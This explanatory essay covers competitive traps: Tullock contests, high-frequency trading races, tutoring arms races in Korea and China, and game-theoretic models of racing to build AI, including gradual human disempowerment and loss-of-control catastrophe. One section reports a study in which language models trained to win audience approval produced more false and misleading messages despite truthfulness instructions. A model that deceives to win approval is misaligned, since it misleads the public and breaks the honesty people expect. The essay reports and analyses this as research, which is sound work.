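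The list is useful, but it rests on the researchers' judgement, and they did not measure what anyone would gain or lose by changing course. A country is in a collective trap if it cannot give up coal on its own because its industry would move abroad. If it burns coal because its voters care less about the future than the present, it has a different problem, which an agreement with its neighbours would not solve.

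The broadest recent account is *Goliath's Curse* (2025) by Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge. Kemp uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest by force. He argues that Goliaths arose where rulers could see, store and seize food, such as grain, where a small group could monopolise weapons, and where people could not easily leave the land. They then spread by conquest and by forcing neighbours to copy them, much as in Schmookler's parable. Kemp adds that Goliaths repeatedly collapse because elites compete for wealth and status, inequality grows, and the society becomes too weak to survive a drought or an invasion.

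He also argues that ordinary people often did better after a collapse, noting that people grew taller after the fall of Rome. In the Malthusian example, if plague and war reduce the population from 400 to 300 and *A* stays at 20, income per head rises from 1 to about 1.15. Taller skeletons might therefore reflect not only lower taxes but also more land for each survivor because so many people had died. The later skeletons also don't include descendants of those who died in the collapse.

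*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument about dependence to artificial intelligence. It argues that economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on slower human decisions may fall behind a rival. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, so the process does not require any AI system to seek power. But together the replacements remove the bargaining power that people would need to reverse the process. Wealth from AI can then buy political influence, which can be used to remove the remaining limits on AI, so people's loss of influence in one area speeds up their loss of influence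 in another.

One objection is that people can keep control without being useful. Pensioners no longer work but still vote and own shares, and AI systems that reliably followed instructions could look after their owners' interests. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners of obedient systems would still compete with each other, and that legal rights depend on institutions' willingness to honour them. They compare the danger to that in oil-rich states, where governments that can live on oil revenue need their citizens' consent less. Sharman's slaving states are an older and harsher case, since their rulers used foreign trade to pay armies and buy off subordinates. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so much may depend on how firmly people control their institutions before those institutions stop needing them.

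## Contests for rank: when everyone's improvement cancels out

Muskets spread among people who risked death or slavery without them, but competition can also force people to adopt a tool when nobody is in danger. A university with 1,000 places admits 1,000 students however hard the applicants study. Competing for a place is a contest, meaning that each person's chance of winning a fixed prize depends on their effort relative to their rivals', and the losers don't get their effort back.

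### The Tullock contest

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 was thinking about firms that lobby for government favours. It works like a raffle in which every unit of effort buys one ticket. Suppose *n* contestants compete for a prize worth *V*. If contestant *i* spends *x*ᵢ and everybody together spends *S*, then *i* wins with probability *x*ᵢ/*S* and can expect

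*V* × *x*ᵢ/*S* − *x*ᵢ

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by (*S* − *x*ᵢ)/*S*², so it is worth *V*(*S* − *x*ᵢ)/*S*². A contestant keeps adding effort until this falls to 1, which is what the unit costs. If all the contestants are alike, each spends the same amount *x* and *S* = *nx*. The condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1, so

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

For a prize of 100, this gives:

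| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Each gains on average | Each would gain if all spent almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

If two rivals both cut their spending from 25 to 2.5, each would still have an even chance of winning and would save 22.5. But either could then raise its spending to about 13 and win 84% of the time, so the high-spending outcome is a collective trap. With many contestants, their combined spending in this trap nearly equals the value of the prize.

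### Tools that cancel out and tools that make things worse

*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses a more general form in which effort *x* produces a performance of *ax*ʳ, and a contestant's chance of winning is their share of total performance. The multiplier *a* is efficiency, and the exponent *r* determines how much a lead in effort improves the chance of winning.

A tool that doubles everyone's *a* does not change anyone's chance of winning. With two rivals, the first one's chance goes from *x*/(*x* + *y*) to 2*x*/(2*x* + 2*y*), which is the same number, so neither has a reason to spend more or less. Similarly, a drug that made every cyclist equally faster would not change the finishing order.

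Both rivals still buy the tool. If only one has it, each spends 22.2 in equilibrium, and the one with the tool wins two times out of three. Its average gain rises from 25 to 44.4, and the other's falls to 11.1. In the adoption game's terms, *g* is 19.4 and *l* is 13.9. At a price of 10, each rival does better by buying the tool whatever the other does, so both end up with 15 instead of 25.

A tool that raises *r* does harm even if it is free, because it makes small leads more decisive. A contestant who spends 60 against 40 wins 60% of the time when *r* is 1 and 69% when *r* is 2. As long as *r* is no more than *n*/(*n* − 1), each contestant spends *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Two rivals with an exponent of 2 spend 50 each, which together equals the whole prize, so on average they gain nothing. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows more generally that average gains are zero once *r* reaches *n*/(*n*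 − 1), which is only 1.11 for ten rivals. More accurate judging can raise *r* because it leaves less to luck, and so can a computer that always serves the earlier of two orders, even if they arrive a millionth of a second apart.

### Real people spend even more

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 laboratory studies of the raffle version. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the formula predicts, and the median excess was 72%. With four contestants, a 72% excess means the group spends 129% of the prize, so its members lose money on average.

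Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, more than 40% of subjects spent money to win a prize of zero. Players also overspend by mistake. A confused player who picks a number at random will, on average, pick a higher one when the limit is higher. When four players competed for a prize of 120, where theory predicts that each will spend 22.5, they spent an average of 29.3 if they had 60 to spend but only 21.0 if they had 40. Overspending also grows with the size of the group. In another experiment, players spent 30% more than predicted in groups of two and 230% more in groups of nine, so the nine together spent almost three times what the prize was worth.

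Part of the overspending comes from how experimenters explain the game. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2020), in *That's the ticket*, had groups of four students compete 30 times for a prize of 160, with a predicted spend of 30 each. Those who read the usual explanation, a formula for the chance of winning, spent 51.7 on average. Those who instead bought numbered tickets and saw the winning number spent 40.7, which cuts the excess in half. Experience may also help. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment on Sheremeta's review, found more overspending in contests that subjects played only once. They warn that the pooled data come from only five Western countries and fall short of the usual standards for combining studies. But people enter many important contests, such as university entrance examinations, only once or twice.

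### Trading in millionths of a second

Trading in financial markets is an unusually well-measured contest. On most exchanges, traders post offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and an offer stands until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels. The exchange's computer handles traders' messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Suppose a firm is offering shares in London at £10.00 when the price of a closely related contract jumps in Chicago, so that the shares are now worth £10.04. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while other fast firms rush to accept it. If one of them accepts before the offer is cancelled, it makes 4 pence a share. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or "sniping". If ten equally fast firms take part, including the owner of the offer, the owner loses the race nine times out of ten. Firms that post offers cover these losses by widening the gap between their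 buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the problem to exchanges processing orders continuously and one by one, which lets somebody profit from being first even when everyone sees the news at the same instant. They also found that years of competition had not made opportunities to profit this way smaller or rarer, but had only raised the speed a firm needed to catch one, much as in the Tullock contest when everyone's efficiency doubles.

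The equipment is expensive. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a straighter cable between Chicago and New Jersey, at a reported cost of $300 million, to cut the round trip from about 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Within a few years, microwave links were faster.

Ordinary market records leave out the losers of these races, so until recently nobody could say how much the races were worth. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms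 accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

The average race was worth only about £2. Together, the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that without the races, trading would cost investors 17% less. They add that the cost, roughly 0.005% of the value traded, is too small for ordinary savers to worry about but matters to large investors.

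The $5 billion is the size of the prize, and nobody has measured how much firms spend to win it. Six equal rivals in a Tullock contest with an exponent of 1 would spend five sixths of it. The real exponent is probably higher, because the exchange's computers processed a slightly later message first in only about 4% of races. The $5 billion is a worldwide estimate based on nine weeks of data from one exchange, and races have become faster since.

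### Batch auctions and their critics

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A lead of five millionths of a second then matters only if the news arrives in the last five millionths of a second before the deadline. If the news comes at a random moment, the chance of that is one in 20,000. Firms that want the stale £10.00 shares must also bid against each other, which pushes the price towards £10.04 and gives most of the gain back to the seller.

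*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that prices go stale if the interval between batch auctions is too long, and that some sniping survives if it is too short. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that batch auctions make everybody wait and leave traders unsure whether their orders will go through.

Other critics credit fast trading with better prices, and they have a point. Aquilina and colleagues agree that trading became much cheaper when computers replaced people on trading floors, and a 2014 study of Nasdaq data by Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan found that high-frequency traders tended to push prices towards their lasting values. But most of the fall in costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over millionths of a second. Trading would still be computerised under batch auctions.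 Prices would reflect news up to a tenth of a second later, which seems unlikely to harm any investment decision.

Exchanges have a reason to keep the race going because, as *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes, they make money from selling speed, for example by renting out space next to their computers. The American exchange IEX, however, acted against the race by delaying all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second.

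Batch auctions have grown in Europe, but only alongside continuous trading. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), reported that open continuous trading declined between 2022 and 2025 while closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and trading directly with dealers grew. Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026), a bulletin from a trading firm, put periodic auctions at 13% of volume in April 2026, against 52% for continuous trading. The growth is weak evidence that investors are avoiding snipers, because EU limits on trading in "dark pools", where traders hide their orders, also pushed business into the auctions. An auction that runs beside a continuous market protects only the orders placed in it, so the race continues in the continuous market.

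### Cram schools in South Korea and China

South Korean families spent about 29 trillion won, or roughly $20 billion, on private tutoring in 2024, and four in five pupils received some. Much of it prepares pupils for a university entrance exam that grades Korean and mathematics by rank. The top 4% get the highest grade however well everyone else does, so giving every pupil an extra hour of tutoring doesn't change the number of top grades.

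South Korea's military government banned most private tutoring in 1980. Wealthy families hired tutors in secret, the government gradually relaxed the ban, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2000. Later governments tried milder rules, such as making cram schools in Seoul close at 10 p.m. The economists Hoon Choi and Álvaro Choi found in 2016 that enforcing this curfew did not significantly reduce the time or money families spent, partly because older pupils switched to other kinds of tutoring.

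The race may also affect how many children people have. Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum built a model in which parents care how their child's education compares with other children's. They estimated in 2024 that South Korea's birth rate would be 28% higher if parents did not make this comparison. The figure depends on the model, but the mechanism is plausible because a couple who must pay for years of tutoring for each child can afford fewer children.

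China took much more drastic action in July 2021, when the government barred companies from teaching core school subjects for profit to pupils in the nine years of compulsory schooling. It also banned classes in these subjects at weekends and in the holidays. The founder of New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, said it had dismissed 60,000 workers. By late 2022, according to the education ministry, the number of centres teaching these subjects in person had fallen from about 124,000 to under 5,000.

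Demand did not fall nearly as much. Parents hired tutors privately, often at much higher prices, and some tutors worked in families' homes under titles such as "housekeeper". By 2024 Reuters was reporting that officials had quietly eased enforcement. The restrictions had closed tutoring companies but added no places at good schools, and the exam at about age 15 still sent a large share of pupils to vocational schools that many parents wanted to avoid.

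The Tullock formula predicts much of this. If the price of effort doubles for everybody, each contestant buys half as much effort and spends the same amount as before. Children may still gain from more free time. But prices did not rise equally for all families, because a rich family could find and afford a secret tutor more easily than a poor one. A ban can therefore make the contest less equal, even if less intense.

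### Language models that compete for approval

Effort in a contest can also harm people outside it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model simulated 20 members of the public and chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of this audience preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the results for falsehoods and other harms.

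The 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the study's abstract come from different training methods. The table compares each gain with the harm from the same model and training method, using the version of the training that included the audience's thoughts. An untrained model would win 50% of the time against itself.

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
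|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which attracted more attention while spreading less disinformation, so gaining attention does not always require deception. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media.

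The gains in the table are purely relative, measured in matches against an untrained rival. Two equally trained rivals would each go back to winning half the time, but the public would still be reading the extra falsehoods. El and Zou did not test this case, but the outcome follows from how they measured success.

Most of the absolute changes are small, and the audience was mostly simulated. In the one test with human judges, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. It is less clear that competition itself caused the harm, because training a model to please an audience might make it less truthful even without rivals, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Much stronger models have since replaced the two tested, and they may respond differently to the same training.

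### Should governments tax positional spending?

The economist Robert Frank has argued since the 1980s that much of what well-off people buy is like effort in a contest. In one of his examples, parents bid against each other for houses near good schools, but however much they all pay, half of all children still go to schools in the bottom half. In *Luxury Fever* (1999) and *The Darwin Economy* (2011), he proposed replacing the income tax with a steeply progressive tax on consumption. A household would report its income, subtract what it had saved and a large allowance, and pay tax on the rest at rates that rise with spending.

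In a Tullock contest, such a tax costs the contestants nothing. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100 and the government adds a 100% tax to whatever they spend. Each used to spend 25 on effort and now spends 12.5 on effort and 12.5 on tax. Each still wins half the time, but the government collects 25 in total to spend on something useful. The Chinese restrictions raised the price of tutoring in a similar way, but much of the extra money went to tutors willing to break the rules.

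Frank's case depends on how much people care about rank. In a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, about half of the respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. Far fewer cared about having more holiday than others. This supports Frank's view that competition draws money and time towards things like bigger houses and away from leisure. But the choices were hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they would actually lose half their income.

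The main objection is that contests also produce discoveries and skills of lasting value. Sheremeta notes that a government might want firms to spend more on research and patent races because other people benefit from the results. Suppose each unit of effort in the two-rival contest produces 0.6 units of public benefit. The rivals spend 50 and the public gets 30, so the contest wastes 20 and a modest tax would help. If each unit produces 1.5 instead, the public gets 75 for the same 50, and a tax that discouraged effort would make society poorer. Tutoring teaches some mathematics that pupils will use later, while a microwave link that saves a few millionths of a second has almost no other use. A tax on all consumption above some level cannot distinguish between these cases, although Frank's exemption for savings would at least protect the money that funds investment.

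A contest can produce something valuable and still attract too much effort. If ten laboratories race to develop the same drug and the first one gets the patent, patients benefit from the drug for decades. But the tenth laboratory may have joined for a one-in-ten chance at the whole patent, even if its work brings the drug to patients only a few weeks sooner.

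## Models of a race to build a dangerous technology first

Some technology races are dangerous because the winner may rush so much that its invention causes a disaster. When ten laboratories race to develop the same drug, by contrast, the losers waste money but do little harm to anyone else. Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. As Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until after the first test in 1945. The United States had pressed ahead because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

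In a race to build a new technology, the first to finish wins the prize, caution slows development, and an accident can harm everyone, including people outside the race. In the arms races of Richardson and Fearon, by contrast, each side accumulates weapons of a known kind and the main danger is war. Governments also have more control over the risk of an accident than over the outbreak of war, since each can decide how carefully its own scientists work.

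### Racing to the precipice

The standard model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had AI in mind, but the model fits any technology where finishing first matters a great deal. It works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
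3. A team's score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its technology works, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, which also leaves every other team with 0. Here *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than recklessness, because dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score.

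Suppose first that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. In equilibrium, all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing to an equally careful rival. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway and now wins less safely. The gain and the cost balance when

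*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is larger than 1

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the same reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take fewer safety precautions than stronger ones.

If everyone knows everything, only the best team's lead over the runner-up, Δ, matters. When the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth just under *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* without provoking a challenge, so it chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

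For two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, the chance of disaster rises as they learn more about each other's and their own capabilities. If they know neither capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If each knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are known to both rivals, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. The lead averages 0.5, but a few leads exceed 1, so average safety is slightly lower and the chance of disaster is 52%.

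The two ignorant rivals are in a collective trap. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.375 to 0.5. But a team that then cut its safety to 0.9 would win 56% of the time, raising its expected payoff slightly further, to 0.508.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
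|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, as the second row shows. But it can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

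Information raises the danger because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether it needs to take risks. A team that knows only its own strength takes them when it is weak, but this leads to disaster only if the other teams are weak too. With full information, two strong teams also take risks if they happen to be close in strength. As μ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak falls as 1/μⁿ, while the chance that the top two are close falls only as 1/μ, which is why full information is twice as dangerous as private knowledge in the third row. With less enmity, as in the last row, full information can be slightly safer than private knowledge.

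### Close rivals and distant ones

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the smallest lead guarantees victory. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues gave the team with the lower score a chance too. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 88% of the time when *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, where *m* is infinite.

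When the model includes luck, learning about a rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. Teams that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead, while teams that learn they are far apart have less reason to, since the laggard would probably lose anyway and the leader can be careful and still probably win. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44 and found that full information was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, full information was safer. Teams that did not know even their own capability were still at least as safe as teams that did.

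A lead can become more decisive as a race goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what the work required, and the United States spent heavily to build a bomb first. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), applies this to AI. If progress comes mainly from running known methods on more computers, a lead in computers is likely to decide the race. If progress depends on new ideas, a team that is behind may have them first, and cutting corners gains less.

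The historical evidence is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as a case where secrecy intensified a race between rivals who were far apart. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the space race, which sped up after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, as a case where open knowledge intensified a close race. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, and the missile race was largely about stockpiling missiles rather than building them first.

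Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness add to the danger, as it would if both teams tested the technology along the way. This makes both teams less careful, because part of the benefit of each team's precautions now goes to its rival. If the danger depends equally on both teams' safety, the two ignorant, bitter rivals above each choose a safety level of 0.375 instead of 0.75, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%.

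### When safety research backfires

In the models so far, each team makes one choice and then wins or loses. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), each of two states chooses in every period whether to deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. A state that learns enough can deploy without any danger.

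In one example, enmity is fairly low (0.3), one state starts a step ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time the leader uses it. The states' choices depend on the risk of the most powerful version. If that risk is above about 20%, both wait, and they use the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. If it is between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version immediately. If it is below about 17%, both rush to deploy the most powerful version they have.

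If safety researchers reduce that risk from 22% to 16% and the example's other numbers stay the same, the overall chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the states no longer wait. Even if the researchers got the risk down to 5%, the overall chance would be slightly over 5%, so the world would have been safer without their work.

Stafford and colleagues found that safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals may already be using their most dangerous version. They suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial improvement until they can make a large one. But the argument assumes that both states know the true risk. Much safety research finds dangers that people had missed, and a state that learns its technology is more dangerous than it thought has a reason to slow down.

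The model also shows that close races are not always the most dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard's older technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard gambles on it. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can hope to win with a safer technology. If the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, it waits, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, waiting can benefit a state, because it keeps learning while it waits.

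### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of teams that race in pairs and copy others that do better, dropping the assumption that teams calculate their best move. A careless team works *v* times as fast as a careful one but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The model measures payoffs per unit of time, so a prize is worth more if it comes sooner.

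The race is a prisoner's dilemma when, for example, *v* = 1.5, *p* = 0.5, and the final prize far outweighs anything the teams earn along the way. If the prize is worth 1 per unit of time to a careful winner, two careful teams get 0.5 each. A careless team racing a careful one gets 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the careful team gets nothing. Two careless teams get half of 0.75 each, or 0.375.

In general, two careful teams do better than two careless ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, which is 33% here. But carefulness tends to spread through the population only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78%. At that point, being careful becomes the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or careless. (From 67% upwards the game is a stag hunt, so careful teams can stay careful if they trust each other.)

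Between 33% and 78%, a rule that enforces caution makes the teams better off. Below 33% it makes them worse off by slowing them down, and above 78% it is unnecessary because they would choose caution anyway. The range in which regulation helps widens with more teams. If the prize is a long way off, speed matters much less than whether inspectors catch careless teams, and teams may even be more careful than is good for them.

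These thresholds are a poor guide to catastrophes because Han and colleagues count only the racers' payoffs, and a racer can lose at most what it has gained. As a result, a 30% chance of disaster can fall in the range where they think regulators should leave teams alone. They found the same thresholds when racers shared the damage, but that version still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

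### Pausing out of self-interest

A disaster is never worse than total defeat in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because both are worth 0 at most enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked what happens if it can be much worse. In their model, two states are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. Each decides whether to race or pause, and four quantities determine what it should do:

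- Δ, the leading state's advantage in capability
- *W*, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- *C*, the cost of losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- σ, technological uncertainty, which makes a lead less certain to bring victory

A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner has been racing and zero if it has been pausing. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

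Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, and let *B* = 0.15/σ. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − exp(−*B*))*q* − 1

If the rival races, the state does better to pause anyway when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(exp(*B*) − 1)*q* − 1

For two equally capable states, *q* is one half and the thresholds are:

| | Both race if *C* is below | Trust decides if *C* is | Both pause if *C* is above |
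|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

The middle column is a stag hunt. In the first row, a catastrophe must be almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good before each state would pause regardless of what the other does. More uncertainty about the technology, or a smaller advantage for the winner, lowers this threshold.

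An unequal race can end differently, with the leader pausing while the laggard races. With *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader has a 95% chance of winning if both choose the same policy, so it pauses even if its rival races. The laggard still races unless *C* is above 3.9, because cutting corners is its only realistic chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

The "pause" in this model is weaker than a moratorium, which would ban building the technology at all. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, only more slowly and with no danger. The result therefore assumes that a pause makes the technology completely safe, and nobody knows whether it would. The model also uses the same 15% for the danger of racing and for the advantage a state gains by racing, although a state might take a large risk to gain very little time.

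Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see *C* as higher. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, and government statements and institutes from 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence that many people are worried, but it doesn't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. One item on their list, President Biden's executive order on AI, was revoked when the administration changed in January 2025.

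### If the winner also loses

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, objects to a step that comes before any of these calculations. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) points out that many people racing is not evidence that racing is in their interest. She compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag in wooden horses before their enemies drag in theirs, without knowing whether each horse holds treasure or soldiers.

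People use the supposed race to justify endangering others, and to dismiss agreements by claiming that rivals would never stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because a side that fell months behind might never catch up.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, sets out the objection as a game. If neither side builds the AI, both get 0. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe winner is worth −1. Whoever wins, a disaster worth −*D* to both sides occurs with probability *p*. A side that races alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) − *pD*, which is better than 0 only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good (*D* = 9), the break-even probability is 10%. The table gives one side's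 payoffs in that case.

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side races | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only the other side races | −1.40 | −2.60 |

The left-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma, and the right-hand column is a stag hunt, in which a side does better to race only if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to race. Grace is therefore right that a large enough danger changes the game. But racing is still the best response to a rival who is certain to race, because the rival may cause the disaster anyway and racing at least offers a chance of avoiding defeat. Aschenbrenner's fear still applies when the two sides don't trust each other not to race.

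Even that depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that the loser finishes its AI too, and that each AI has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both sides race, the chance of disaster is 36% and each side's expected payoff is −3.24, which is worse than the −2.60 it would get by pausing while the other raced. Pausing is then best whatever the rival does. Allowing for the loser's carelessness made the race more dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where states could not stay out of it, but in this example they can, and the added risk gives them a reason to.

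### The assumptions that decide the matter

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how bad a disaster would be compared with losing. Armstrong and colleagues treat it as no worse than total defeat, so the teams in their model always have some reason to race. In the LessWrong game, if disaster is as bad as victory is good, a side should race against a pausing rival unless the chance of disaster is above 50%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1%. No experiment can settle which figure is right, because it depends on what a government or company cares about. A leader who thinks mostly about the next few years may rate the harm of a disaster far lower than someone who counts future generations.

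The chance of disaster is a question of fact, but nobody can measure it reliably, and surveys can only collect opinions. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If *D* is 9, their estimates imply a stag hunt, or something close to one, while the estimates of many of the other researchers imply a prisoner's dilemma.

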